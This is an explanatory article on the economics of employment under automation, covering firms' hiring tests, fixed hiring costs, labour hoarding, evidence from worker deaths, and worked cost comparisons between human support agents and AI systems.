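# Why profit-maximising firms pay workers, and when they stop: the economics of employment under automation

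## Why a firm pays anyone: the basic terms

Employment is an arrangement in which a person works under a firm's direction in return for pay. The economics of employment studies why firms employ people, how many they employ, what they pay them and when they stop employing them. People have long worried that machines will take their jobs. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to help workers who had lost their jobs to automation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026). People now have the same worry about generative AI, software that produces text, code or images, because it can do some tasks that used to require a long education.

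### The floor and the ceiling

Every dollar of wages comes out of profit, so a profit-maximising firm pays a worker only if two conditions hold. The first is that the worker brings in money the firm would not otherwise have. The second is that the worker is free to leave, so a firm that paid nothing would soon have no workers.

In an invented example, a furniture workshop with four joiners hires a fifth and sells $50 more furniture an hour as a result. The extra timber, varnish and delivery cost $20. The workshop's *margin*, meaning its revenue minus the materials and other non-labour costs that rise with output, goes up by $30 an hour. That $30 is the fifth joiner's *added margin*, the extra margin the firm earns because it has one more worker. (Economists use a closely related measure, the marginal revenue product of labour.) The workshop gains if the fifth joiner costs less than $30 an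 hour and loses if they cost more, so the added margin is a ceiling on what the firm will pay.

The lowest wage that will keep a worker depends on their *outside option*. This is the best they could get by leaving, whether through another job, self-employment or benefits. If a kitchen fitter across town would pay the joiner $18 an hour for work they like just as well, the workshop must pay at least $18 to keep them.

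A job can exist when the ceiling is above the floor. Here, any wage between $18 and $30 leaves both sides better off than they would be without the job, and the wage determines how they split the $12 difference. At $24, the workshop keeps $6 an hour and the joiner gets $6 more than the outside option, a surplus known as *worker rent*. At $19, the workshop keeps $11 and the joiner's rent is $1. Where the wage falls in this range depends on bargaining, on how easily each side could replace the other, and on what the firm wants from its staff besides turning up.

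Neither limit measures how hard the work is or how much good it does. A very productive worker with poor alternatives may earn little, and a firm can lose a worker it wanted to keep because another firm had more to gain from hiring them.

### What a worker costs, and which worker counts

The wage is only part of what the firm pays. Private employers in the United States spent an average of $46.89 an hour on each worker in June 2026, of which $32.82 went to wages and $14.07 to benefits such as paid leave and legally required contributions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). A worker's *loaded cost* is everything they cost the firm, including the wage, payroll tax, benefits, equipment, space and supervision. The Bureau's figure leaves out the last three.

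The ceiling applies to the loaded cost. If wages make up 70 per cent of the joiner's cost, as in the Bureau's average, an added margin of $30 supports a wage of at most $21. If the kitchen fitter's job comes with similar benefits, the room above the $18 floor shrinks from $12 to $3. In the Bureau's figures, wages make up 80 per cent of the cost of part-time workers and 68.5 per cent for full-time workers, so the same $30 would support a part-time wage of $24 and a full-time wage of about $20.50.

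A firm can also misjudge a hire by comparing the worker's cost with the average margin per worker instead of the margin that worker adds. Suppose the four original joiners earned the workshop a margin of $160 an hour, or $40 each, and the fifth raises the total to $190, or $38 each. At a loaded cost of $35 an hour, all five look worth keeping if judged by the average. But the fifth adds only $30, so the workshop would make $5 an hour more with four. The average is higher than the added margin because the first four joiners already had the best saws and the most profitable orders. Revenue per employee is also an average, so it can be high even when a firm's next hire would lose money.

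A firm usually pays a worker to do a mixture of tasks. A *task* is one piece of work, such as cutting a board or quoting a price to a customer, and a *job* is a bundle of tasks. *Automation* means giving a task that a person did to a machine or to software, including AI. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because a firm can automate some of a worker's tasks and still employ the worker. The Congressional Research Service notes that after cash machines spread through US banks in the 1970s and 1980s, tellers moved from dispensing cash to explaining financial services. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) similarly argues that evidence on which tasks AI can do does not establish whether a firm will adopt it, or whether anyone will lose their job.

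### Why firms employ people instead of buying the work

The floor and the ceiling would still apply if the workshop had no employees. It could buy each table leg and each coat of varnish from independent joiners at an agreed price, and owe nobody anything on a slow afternoon. Something else must explain why it hires employees instead.

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms hire workers instead of buying each piece of work on the market because there is "a cost of using the price mechanism". Buyers have to find out the going price, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each piece of work. Employment replaces these with a single contract, under which the worker accepts the firm's directions, within limits, in return for pay. A firm that wants someone's services for a long period cannot say in advance exactly what it will need, and the worker may not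 much mind which of several tasks they do, so the contract states only the limits and the firm fills in the details later. In Coase's example, a workman moves to another department because someone orders him to, not because prices have changed. Managing people also has costs, which rise as a firm grows, so Coase expected firms to expand until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as buying it on the market.

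Herbert Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled the forecasting point as a choice between two contracts. A sales contract fixes the task in advance. An employment contract fixes the pay and lets the employer choose the task later. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, ran an experiment on this choice, and the results show what the right to choose later is worth. Participants playing the employer could buy one of three tasks from participants playing the worker. Each task's earnings depended on which of two equally likely situations arose after the parties agreed a contract.

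| | Cost to the worker | Revenue in situation 1 | Revenue in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 160 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Task 3 | 130 | 190 | 230 |

A sales contract for task 1 yields 95 points on average, to be shared between the two sides. One for task 2 yields 140 in revenue minus 40 in cost, or 100. An employer who can wait and then order task 1 in situation 1 and task 2 in situation 2 produces 160 every time, so the flexibility is worth 60 points more than the better sales contract.

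The same right lets the employer order task 3, which always brings the employer 30 points more than the sensible choice and costs the worker 130. When the experimenters matched people anonymously, employers did this in about half of the employment contracts. Workers grew wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40 per cent. When partners could recognise each other and a mistreated worker could refuse to deal with the same employer again, far fewer employers abused the right, and employment made up more than 80 per cent of contracts. Laboratory points represent a working life only crudely, but the same mechanism applies outside the laboratory. Apart from the law, the worker's ability to go elsewhere is what limits an employer's orders, and it protects the worker's pay too.

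Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, disputes the idea that firms adapt better by directing employees than by buying services on the market. A firm that needs its database fixed today and its website tomorrow can ask a freelance specialist to do each job. The difference, Raith argues, is that the freelancer may decline or charge extra, while the employee has promised to be available. That promise has value even in a job with a single task.

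Suppose a worker's time is worth $10 an hour to them on half of all days and $26 on the other half, depending on what else they could be doing, and only the worker knows which kind of day it is. The work is worth $30 an hour to the firm every day. Hiring day by day, the firm can offer $26, hear yes every time and keep $4. Or it can offer $10, hear yes half the time and keep $20 on those days, an average of $10. Under employment it pays one steady wage close to the average of $18 and keeps nearly $12. The wage must sit a little above $18, or the worker would have nothing to lose by staying away on a $26 day. In Raith's model it equals

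wage = average cost + (1 − δ) × (highest cost − average cost),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period's payoffs relative to this one's. With δ at 0.9 the wage is $18.80 and the firm keeps $11.20. With δ below 0.75, as when the two sides deal with each other only now and then, hiring by the day is more profitable.

This also explains why jobs contain several tasks. A steady wage makes sense only if the worker regularly has something to do. A small firm may not have enough work for a database manager or a website manager, but it may well have enough for one person who does both. Raith finds that buying each piece of work is better than employing workers when many people can do the same task at short notice, as with ride-hailing drivers.

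### What the contract changes when a machine takes a task

A firm that buys logos one at a time stops buying them when software can draw them. If the firm instead employs someone to draw logos, that person is still on the payroll after software takes over the task, and the firm has the right to give them other work.

The early evidence on AI fits this difference. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, followed thousands of firms using payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. Some would have stopped anyway, since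 Stevens selected firms that were buying at the start, and Stevens notes that the pattern does not show a fall in the total demand for labour. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* attributes the speed of the shift to freelance contracts, which cover well-defined tasks and which a firm can let lapse without severance or a formal process.

Firms that automate have often kept their existing employees and moved them into new tasks. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) followed German workers through the spread of industrial robots between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, and new jobs in services made up for the loss. Yet people who already worked in the affected industries became more likely to stay at their plants, because they moved into new and often better paid tasks there. The loss fell mainly on young people, for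 whom manufacturers had fewer openings, and on workers who had to leave their plants, whose earnings dropped. In *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2022) also find that firms adopting new technology retrained routine workers for more abstract jobs, though older workers were an important exception. Institutions probably account for part of this, since job losses in Germany were concentrated in areas with weaker unions.

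Reassigning a worker helps only if the firm has other work worth the person's cost. There are modest signs of reassignment with generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research in which chatbot users put most of the time they saved into other work. About 8 per cent of users reported entirely new tasks, compared with 17 per cent where employers actively encouraged use. The paper also cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant cut the time people spent on email without changing how many tasks they did or which ones.

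AI could also weaken firms' reason to employ people. Coase observed in a footnote that an invention such as the telephone may lower both the cost of managing people and the cost of buying on the market, and that firms shrink if it lowers the market's cost more. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which Coase thought employment reduced. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and prices that are hard to compare, so AI could favour either employment or the market. If buying work on the market becomes cheaper than employing people, more people will sell their work by the piece, without an employer to find them their next task.

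### Three ways a job can end

The joiner adds $30 an hour, could earn $18 elsewhere and has a loaded cost of $28, of which $19.60 is the wage.

The added margin can fall. If customers lose interest in oak tables, prices drop, and the fifth joiner now adds only $22. A pay cut cannot make the job profitable, because even the lowest wage the joiner would accept, $18, has a loaded cost of nearly $26.

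The cost of employing a worker can rise. If the kitchen fitter raises its offer to $22, matching it would cost the workshop more than $31 an hour, so the joiner leaves for better pay. A jump in insurance premiums could also end the job, but the joiner would then have no better offer to go to.

A job can also end because something else can do the work more cheaply. Suppose a machine can do everything the joiner does for $15 an hour, all costs included. Orders and table prices haven't changed, and the joiner still needs $18 an hour to stay. But the workshop can now get the same $30 of margin for $15, so it has no reason to pay a person more than that. The ceiling on the joiner's wage has dropped below the floor, though the joiner is as good at the work as before.

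## The hiring test: a worker must add more margin than they cost

A firm can compare added margin with loaded cost for each extra worker, as the workshop did for the fifth joiner. It makes the most profit by hiring up to the last worker who adds more margin than they cost.

### Deriving the rule

Let M(L) stand for the margin a firm earns each week with L workers, and c for the weekly loaded cost of one worker. Leaving aside fixed costs such as rent, the firm's weekly profit is

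profit = M(L) − c × L.

If the firm takes on one more worker, so that its staff grows from L − 1 to L, its profit changes by

M(L) − M(L − 1) − c.

The added margin of the Lth worker is M(L) − M(L − 1). Hiring that worker raises profit if the added margin is greater than the worker's cost, c, and lowers it if it is smaller. A firm that could buy labour in tiny amounts would keep hiring until the added margin equalled c. Since firms hire whole workers, most stop a little before that point. The rule assumes that each extra worker adds less than the one before, which is usual when a firm has a fixed number of machines and a limited number of customers nearby.

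A hypothetical firm repairs household appliances. It charges $200 a job and spends $60 on parts, so it earns a margin of $140 a job. A technician costs $1,500 a week. With one technician, the firm completes 20 jobs a week. A second adds 18, and the next four add 15, 12, 9 and 6. Each adds fewer jobs than the last because they have to drive further and wait longer for calls.

| Technicians | Extra jobs | Added margin at $140 a job | Profit at $140 a job | Added margin at $110 a job | Profit at $110 a job |
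|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2,800 | $1,300 | $2,200 | $700 |
| 2 | 18 | $2,520 | $2,320 | $1,980 | $1,180 |
| 3 | 15 | $2,100 | $2,920 | $1,650 | $1,330 |
| 4 | 12 | $1,680 | $3,100 | $1,320 | $1,150 |
| 5 | 9 | $1,260 | $2,860 | $990 | $640 |
| 6 | 6 | $840 | $2,200 | $660 | −$200 |

At $140 a job, the firm hires four technicians. A fifth would add $1,260 a week but cost $1,500, so the firm would lose $240 a week by hiring them, even though five technicians would bring in an average of $2,072 each.

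The order in which the firm hired its technicians doesn't matter. If the first one hired resigned, the others would take over the nearest customers, and the firm would lose 12 jobs a week, not 20. When all four are equally skilled, each adds $1,680.

### When a firm must cut its price to sell more

A worker's added margin depends on how much more the firm produces with them and on what it earns from the extra output. Economists call the extra output the worker's *marginal product*. A wheat farm can sell another tonne without affecting the market price, so for the farm

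added margin = (price − materials per unit) × marginal product.

If there are no material costs, this is the price times the marginal product, the form most textbooks use. The fourth technician's $1,680 comes from the same formula, ($200 − $60) × 12, and assumes that customers will book the extra 12 jobs at $200.

A worker whose jobs bring in more than the worker costs may still not be worth hiring if the firm must cut its price to get those jobs. Suppose the firm has three technicians doing 53 jobs a week, and it can find 12 more customers only by cutting its price from $200 to $190. The new jobs earn $130 each after parts, or $1,560 in total, which would cover a fourth technician's cost. But the firm also earns $10 less on each of its 53 existing jobs, a loss of $530. The fourth technician therefore adds only $1,030 in margin, which is less than they cost, so the firm stays at three.

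A general formula for this uses the *elasticity of demand*, E_D, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm cuts its price by 1 per cent. To sell one more unit on top of Q units, a firm that charges a price P must lower the price by P ÷ (Q × E_D). Across all Q units, that costs it P ÷ E_D. The revenue from the extra unit, called *marginal revenue*, is what remains:

marginal revenue = price × (1 − 1/E_D).

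The added margin is then the marginal product multiplied by the difference between marginal revenue and the cost of materials per unit. The repair firm cuts its price by $10, about 5 per cent, to sell 12 more jobs, about 20 per cent more, so the elasticity of demand is about 4. At $195, halfway between the two prices, an extra job adds $195 × 3/4, or about $146, to revenue. Subtracting parts leaves about $86 per job, so the 12 jobs again add about $1,030.

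The more easily customers switch to a rival, the higher the elasticity and the closer the firm comes to the wheat farm's position. At an elasticity of 1, an extra sale adds nothing to total revenue, so the firm would do better to raise its price than to hire anyone.

### Good workers and falling sales

Firms want labour because customers want what it produces. In his lecture slides, the MIT economist David Autor calls the demand for all labour a "derived demand" for this reason (Autor (2026), *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). If the repair firm's parts go up from $60 to $90 a job, or a rival forces its price down to $170, the margin on each job falls to $110. The fourth technician then adds $1,320 a week but costs $1,500, so the firm does best with three.

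The firm lays off one technician because of the price of parts, though all four repair appliances as quickly and as well as they did the week before. It may choose the slowest or the newest. The firm would break even on the fourth technician at a margin of $125 a job, when 12 extra jobs just cover the $1,500 cost. If the margin rose to $170, a fifth technician would add $1,530, so the firm would hire someone it had previously turned away, even if that person's skills hadn't changed.

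### Why firms keep workers they would not hire

The calculation so far leaves out the costs of hiring, such as advertising, interviews, training and the work lost while a new technician learns. These costs make a new technician more expensive than one already on the payroll.

In 1962 the American economist Walter Oi described labour as a "quasi-fixed" factor of production, partly like raw materials, which a firm buys as it needs them, and partly like a machine, which it pays for in advance. Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016) quotes his description of fixed employment costs as "an investment by the firms in its labor force". Oi's *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (1983) traced the idea to J. M. Clark, who argued in 1923 that a specially trained worker, like an idle machine, could be an overhead cost.

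Suppose the repair firm spends $15,000 to recruit and train a technician, and technicians stay for 100 weeks on average. That comes to $150 a week. The firm should hire only if it expects the technician to add at least $1,650 of margin a week, enough to cover the $150 and the $1,500 weekly cost of employing them. Dismissing the technician later would not recover the $15,000, so the firm gains by keeping anyone who adds more than $1,500 a week.

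Oi's version allows for interest. If W is the worker's running cost for each period and F is the one-off cost of hiring them, the firm hires until

added margin = W + q, where q = F ÷ (sum of 1/(1 + r)^t over the periods the worker is expected to stay).

Here r is the interest rate and t counts the periods. At 5 per cent a year over two years of 50 weeks, q is $161 a week instead of $150. The firm keeps the worker for as long as the added margin exceeds W alone.

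At a margin of $130 a job, the fourth technician adds $1,560. A firm that already has four technicians keeps them all, but a firm with three technicians and the same customers and costs doesn't hire a fourth. The number of people a firm employs therefore depends partly on how many it employed before.

Oi measured this effect by the ratio q/(W + q), which he called the degree of fixity. For the technician it is $150 out of $1,650, or 9 per cent, so a technician who barely passed the hiring test is worth keeping unless their added margin falls by more than 9 per cent. If a specialist had the same weekly cost but took $75,000 to recruit and train, the ratio would be a third. Oi expected occupations with a high degree of fixity to have steadier employment and lower staff turnover, and reported that empirical tests generally confirmed this. Differences in fixity help explain why unskilled workers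 tend to lose their jobs first in a recession.

If technicians resigned after only 50 weeks, the firm would have to recover $300 a week from each one, which would raise the hiring threshold to $1,800. At $140 a job, the firm would hire three.

Dismissing a worker also costs money, in notice, severance pay and sometimes legal fees. In *Hiring and Firing*, Booth, Chen and Zoega (1999) analysed a firm that faces such costs and doesn't know how productive its workers will be in future. Such a firm requires higher productivity to hire a worker than to keep one. If the repair firm owed $3,000 to anyone it dismissed, it would keep a loss-making technician for longer and be slower to hire. With an even chance of having to pay, it would expect to spend $1,500 on severance, which adds $15 a week to the cost of each new technician. A law that makes dismissal expensive therefore protects people who have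 jobs and makes it harder for others to get one.

Hiring costs also affect how long people work, because they are *quasi-fixed*, meaning that they do not rise with hours. The textbook guide *Quasi-Fixed Labor Costs and Their Effects on Demand* explains that a firm that needs more labour can choose between more workers and longer hours. If wages make up 70 per cent of the technician's $1,500 weekly cost, the same share as for the average American worker, the wage is about $26 an hour over a 40-hour week. An hour of overtime at one and a half times that rate costs the firm about $42 with payroll tax. An hour from a new technician costs $37.50 plus nearly $4 for recruitment and training, or about $41. An hour of overtime therefore costs the firm almost the same as an hour from a new hire, and the firm can stop paying for overtime when the work runs out.

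### Staff held through a slump

When the margin fell to $110 a job, the fourth technician began to lose the firm $180 a week. If the firm lets the technician go and business then recovers, it will have to spend $15,000 on a replacement. Losses of $180 a week would take about 83 weeks to reach that sum. A firm that expects the slump to last a year therefore loses less by keeping all four technicians, unless the fourth is likely to resign in the meantime.

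Economists call this *labour hoarding*. If it is common, productivity should fall when demand falls. Suppose the repair firm has four technicians doing 65 jobs a week, and bookings fall to 53. Cutting to three technicians would raise weekly jobs per technician from about 16 to nearly 18, while keeping all four would lower the figure to about 13.

For half a century most economists expected productivity to rise in slumps. Biddle (2014), in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept*, traces this belief to arguments like Wesley Mitchell's. Mitchell wrote in 1913 that firms dismiss their least efficient workers first, that overtime in a boom tires people out, and that people work harder when they fear for their jobs. Some evidence supported this view. In 1922 Paul Douglas reported that Chicago bricklayers had laid 1,500 to 1,600 bricks a day in 1914–16 but only 700 to 800 in the boom of 1918–20.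 Output per worker in the tyre factories of Akron, Ohio, doubled between the start of 1920 and mid-1921, a recession year.

Thor Hultgren of the National Bureau of Economic Research tested the belief with data from many more industries in 1960. He compared the hours of labour per unit of output at the peaks and troughs of production. Hours per unit fell in 83 of 90 expansions and rose in 70 of 99 contractions, so productivity usually fell in slumps. Economists then used the costs of hiring, firing and training to explain why a profit-seeking firm would pay for labour it did not need at the time.

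Hultgren's figures probably overstate how much hoarding there was. Mitchell came to think that modern plants work most efficiently at the output they were designed for. A furnace may need the same crew whether it is full or half empty, so hours per unit can rise in a slump even if the firm has no workers it could spare.

### What happens when a worker dies

To see whether firms follow the hiring test, a researcher would ideally remove a worker at random and observe the effects. Ordinary departures are a poor substitute because people leave failing firms and firms dismiss people when sales fall. Unexpected deaths are a better substitute because they are closer to random.

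*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study 33,983 worker deaths at firms with between 3 and 30 full-time staff. It counts only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. It pairs each firm with a similar one where a worker of the same age, sex and education, with similar earnings, had not died. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the deaths.

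In the first year, firms that lost a worker hired 0.40 more people than the comparison firms but still had 0.34 fewer workers. The staffing gap shrank to 0.12 the following year and was indistinguishable from zero after that. On average, then, the lost workers had been worth replacing. If many workers had added less than they cost, firms would have left more of the posts empty. The result does not prove that firms calculate added margins, since an owner who is used to a staff of fourteen would also refill the post.

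The deaths also raised the remaining workers' pay by €187, or 0.66 per cent, in the first year, and made them slightly more likely to stay at the firm. If firms could replace a worker at no cost, they would hire someone else and nobody's pay would change. Jäger and colleagues considered whether firms were compensating staff for a sadder or more dangerous workplace, but in that case more people should have left, and fewer did.

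The researchers used a model of how firms set wages to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of the worker's annual salary. In surveys of employers, recruitment and training cost about one month's pay. The model's estimate also includes the loss of a person who knew the work and the raises that kept colleagues from leaving. It is much less direct, because it depends on the model and on a small change in pay. Even so, it would have to be far too high for the true cost to be only a month's pay.

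These findings are hard to reconcile with Oi's 1983 conclusion that skills specific to one employer matter only in firms with a thousand or more workers. Replacing a worker appears to be costly even in firms with no more than a few dozen.

The German records contain no usable revenue figures, so they cannot show what a worker added. Isen (2013), in *Essays on Labor and Public Economics*, had these figures for small firms in the United States. Isen linked payroll records, which covered two-thirds of American workers and firms, to business tax returns and death records to study what happened after a worker died in an accident. Employment took two years to recover, much as in Germany. Revenue fell by more than labour costs did. Isen found no change in other costs, such as materials and rent, so the fall in revenue is a reasonable measure of the worker's added margin. After allowing for taxes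 and benefits, Isen concluded that firms pay workers on average no more than 85 per cent of what they add.

In the simplest version of the hiring test, the last worker's cost and added margin should be about equal. Part of the gap between them may arise because small firms cannot hire a fraction of a worker. The fourth repair technician, for example, costs only 89 per cent of the margin they add, but the firm is still right not to hire a fifth, who would cost more than they add.

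Replacement costs can account for more of the gap. The German workers who died had been with their firms for about nine years. Spread over nine years, a replacement cost of 65 per cent of salary comes to 7 per cent a year, and one of 278 per cent to 31 per cent a year. A firm that must recover those sums would pay its workers between 76 and 93 per cent of what they add, a range that includes Isen's figure. The calculation mixes two countries and ignores interest, so it shows only that replacement costs of this size are compatible with Isen's figure. Isen also found a wider gap for workers who had been at the firm longer, which fits the idea that firms are recovering what they spent on training. Employers' power to hold wages down may also explain some of the gap. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) finds that this power is widespread.

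### How well a firm can measure added margin

Isen could estimate an average because there were many deaths to compare. A single firm has no such data. Its monthly revenue varies by more than one worker's contribution, and it cannot see what it would have earned without that worker. The method also works poorly for larger firms. Jäger and colleagues left out firms with more than 30 full-time staff because one death changes the average there too little to detect, and the firms they studied account for only about 31 per cent of German employment covered by social security.

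Some of what a worker adds also takes time to appear. Akerman and Holzheu (2026) used Swedish records to find which products workers had experience with from earlier employers, then looked at firms where one of those workers died unexpectedly. The death of a worker with average experience of a product lowered the firm's chance of starting to sell that product by about 0.7 percentage points, or 27 per cent of the usual rate. A manager who compared the worker's pay with current sales would have missed this loss, because it consisted of products the firm never launched.

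A manager who applies the hiring test usually has to estimate how much margin a worker adds. The estimate can be good for a repair technician, because the firm can count the jobs they complete, but it is much harder to make for a payroll clerk or anyone else whose department records no revenue.

### When a team produces the output together

Much work is harder to divide than appliance repair. If two people carry a heat pump up a flight of stairs, no one can sensibly say how much of the carrying each did. Critics of the theory conclude that the individual worker's added margin is a fiction, and that a rule based on it can't describe how firms decide whom to employ.

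The hiring test compares the firm's margin with and without the worker, so nobody has to divide the output between workers. From the worker's side, Autor asks whether we would be missed if we decided not to go to work today. Suppose a pair of heat-pump installers earns the firm a margin of $4,000 a week, and either of them working alone could earn $600 from small jobs. If one leaves, the firm loses $3,400 a week, which is that worker's added margin however the two split the work.

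The German data on worker deaths show that workers affect how much their colleagues are worth to the firm. The pay of the remaining staff rose when a non-manager died but fell when a manager died, most of all among people in other occupations. Few managers died, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction suggests that the remaining staff became less valuable to the firm without someone to plan and supervise their work.

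The objection does show that a firm cannot always pay every worker all of what they add. The two installers add $3,400 each, so paying them that much would cost $6,800, but the firm earns only $4,000 from their work. How they and the firm split the $4,000 depends on bargaining.

Because output is joint, the firm also has to test groups as well as individuals. At a cost of $1,500 each, the pair earns the firm a profit of $1,000 a week. A manager who considered one hire at a time would never employ the first installer, who alone would add only $600. If the pair's margin fell to $2,800, each installer would still add $2,200 when the other was already employed, so the manager would keep both and the firm would lose $200 a week.

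## When a machine is cheaper than a worker

A worker who easily passes the hiring test can still lose the job if a machine does the same work for less, as the $15-an-hour machine did in the furniture workshop.

The workshop earns the same added margin whether the joiner or the machine does the work, so the choice depends only on what each costs. If the joiner costs $28 an hour and the machine costs $15, the workshop gains $13 an hour by switching to the machine, whether the work adds $300 an hour or $30.

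A task is still worth doing only if it adds more margin than it costs. Suppose sanding the undersides of tables would add $20 of margin an hour. The workshop wouldn't pay a person $28 an hour to do it, but it would pay $15 an hour for the machine. Cheap machines therefore take over some of the work people do and make it profitable to do some work nobody did before.

### Cost per acceptable unit

A machine and a person rarely work at the same speed, so a firm has to compare what each costs per unit of output. It gains by automating a task when

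machine's cost per acceptable unit < worker's hourly cost ÷ acceptable units the worker produces per hour.

The loaded cost, which adds benefits, payroll taxes and overhead to the wage, is a better measure of a worker's hourly cost than the wage alone, which textbooks often use. The firm should subtract anything it would still pay for after the worker stopped doing the task, such as the lease on their office. It also gains from the time saved only if it can stop paying for that time or find another use for it, which depends on how the worker's tasks fit together.

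A well-paid worker can be harder to replace than a low-paid one. An engraver who costs $60 an hour and finishes 20 plates an hour costs $3 a plate, while a trainee who costs $20 an hour and finishes four costs $5. A machine that costs $4 a plate would be cheaper than the trainee but not the engraver. Anything that raises pay without raising output, such as a worker rent, makes a machine more attractive.

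The word "acceptable" matters because spoiled output also costs money. If a machine engraves 100 plates for $300 and spoils 40 of them, each good plate costs $5, plus the cost of sorting the good plates from the spoiled ones.

### What an AI answer costs

It is harder to count AI's acceptable output, because a wrong answer can look like a right one. The cost of an AI answer therefore has several parts:

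The average cost of using AI for a task includes the usage fee and the cost of checking the output. It also includes the cost of doing the task by hand, multiplied by the share of tasks that have to be redone, and the cost of an error, multiplied by the share of tasks with a hidden error.

In a hypothetical example, a software company's support agents cost $30 an hour and answer five customer requests, or tickets, an hour, so each ticket costs $6. The company buys an AI system that drafts the answers. The provider charges by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and a draft costs 50 cents. Agents spend two minutes checking each draft, reject 30 per cent and answer those tickets by hand.

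| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost per ticket | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | 2 minutes at $30 an hour | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Redoing failures | 30% × $6 | $1.80 | $3.30 |
| Hidden errors | 2% × $200 | $4.00 | $7.30 |

Without hidden errors, the system saves the company $2.70 a ticket. If it cost $200,000 to connect the system to the company's customer records and train the staff, the company would recover this *integration cost* after about 74,000 tickets. That takes nine months at 100,000 tickets a year, but more than seven years at 10,000, by which time the company would probably have replaced the system.

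Some wrong answers will get past the check. If 2 per cent of tickets contain an undetected error that costs the company $200 in refunds, lost customers or legal claims, the average cost rises to $7.30 and the company loses $1.30 a ticket. It breaks even when 1.35 per cent of tickets contain such an error.

This assumes that agents working by hand never make such errors. If they make one in 1 per cent of tickets, a ticket handled by hand really costs $8, and the AI system is once again cheaper. The company therefore needs to know both error rates, and it can't easily count errors that nobody noticed.

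Agents' time accounts for $2.80 of the $3.30, so cheaper AI makes little difference. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold fall in the company's usage fee would save only 45 cents per ticket, while reducing the share of rejected drafts from 30 to 10 per cent would save $1.20.

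Failure rates differ greatly between tasks, even for the same AI system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on tests at the AI company OpenAI of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agents failed at 21 per cent of tasks that involved checking on the training of AI models and 75 per cent of complex coding tasks. If the support company's other costs stayed the same, a 21 per cent failure rate would bring the cost of a ticket down to $2.76. At 75 per cent, a ticket would cost $6 and the company would save nothing.

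The company could also send the drafts unchecked. This saves $1 a ticket, but 30 per cent of customers receive a bad answer and write in again. If the only consequence is that an agent has to answer by hand, the average cost is $2.30. The check is worth paying for only if each bad answer does more than $3.33 of further harm on average. Automatic replies therefore make sense for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about tax.

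### Replacing someone already on the payroll

A firm that replaces an existing worker must also count the cost of dismissing them. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, a simulation of a labour market, uses this condition:

(worker's cost per period − AI's cost per period) × number of periods > firing cost.

Suppose the support company handles 100,000 tickets a year with ten agents, who each cost $60,000 a year. With the AI system, checking and redoing drafts takes about 9,300 hours a year, so five agents are enough. Dismissing the other five saves $300,000 a year in pay, and the system costs $50,000 a year in usage fees, so the company saves a net $50,000 a year per dismissed agent. If a dismissal costs $20,000, the company gains only if the agent would otherwise have stayed for more than about five months, so it would do better to keep an agent who plans to retire in three months.

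Dismissing the five agents and integrating the system together cost $300,000, which the company recovers in 14 months. If the system then performs badly, the company must pay to recruit and train new agents, so a firm that doubts the technology has a reason to wait.

A firm that fills a vacancy with AI pays no firing cost, so the AI only has to be cheaper than a new worker. In Fofanah's simulation, 300 people and some AI systems apply for jobs at 25 firms. When AI cost 70 or 80 per cent of the human wage, firms dismissed about 22 people in each run. At 90 per cent they dismissed nobody, because the saving no longer covered the firing cost. Yet about 22 fewer people had jobs than in a market without AI, because AI systems had filled openings that people would have taken.

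In the simulation, fewer people lost out when AI was cheapest, because firms then expanded. The simulation demonstrates a mechanism and does not forecast how many jobs AI will take. Its wages never change, and each AI system applies to several firms at a time, while a person applies to about one. But the gap between the two thresholds doesn't depend on those assumptions. An AI system may be cheap enough to fill a vacancy before it is cheap enough to justify dismissing a worker.

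### Why the last part of a task costs most

The support company could pay for a more accurate system and need fewer agents to check its work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model how far a firm should go. They study computer vision, software that classifies images, as when a factory looks for defects or a radiologist reads a scan. In their model, a task costs the firm

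pay × (1 − v × r) + cost of the AI system,

where v is the share of the task that depends on vision and r is the share of that visual work the system takes over. A more accurate system raises r, but it also costs more to build.

Li and colleagues convert a system's accuracy into time saved by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and the software narrows the list to five. By their logarithmic measure, the software has done 74 per cent of the work. (The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2 and that of 5 is 1.6, so the software has removed 4.6 of the 6.2 units of uncertainty.) The measure is based on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when the outcome was more uncertain. It may overstate the savings, since telling five similar species apart can take longer than ruling out the other 495.

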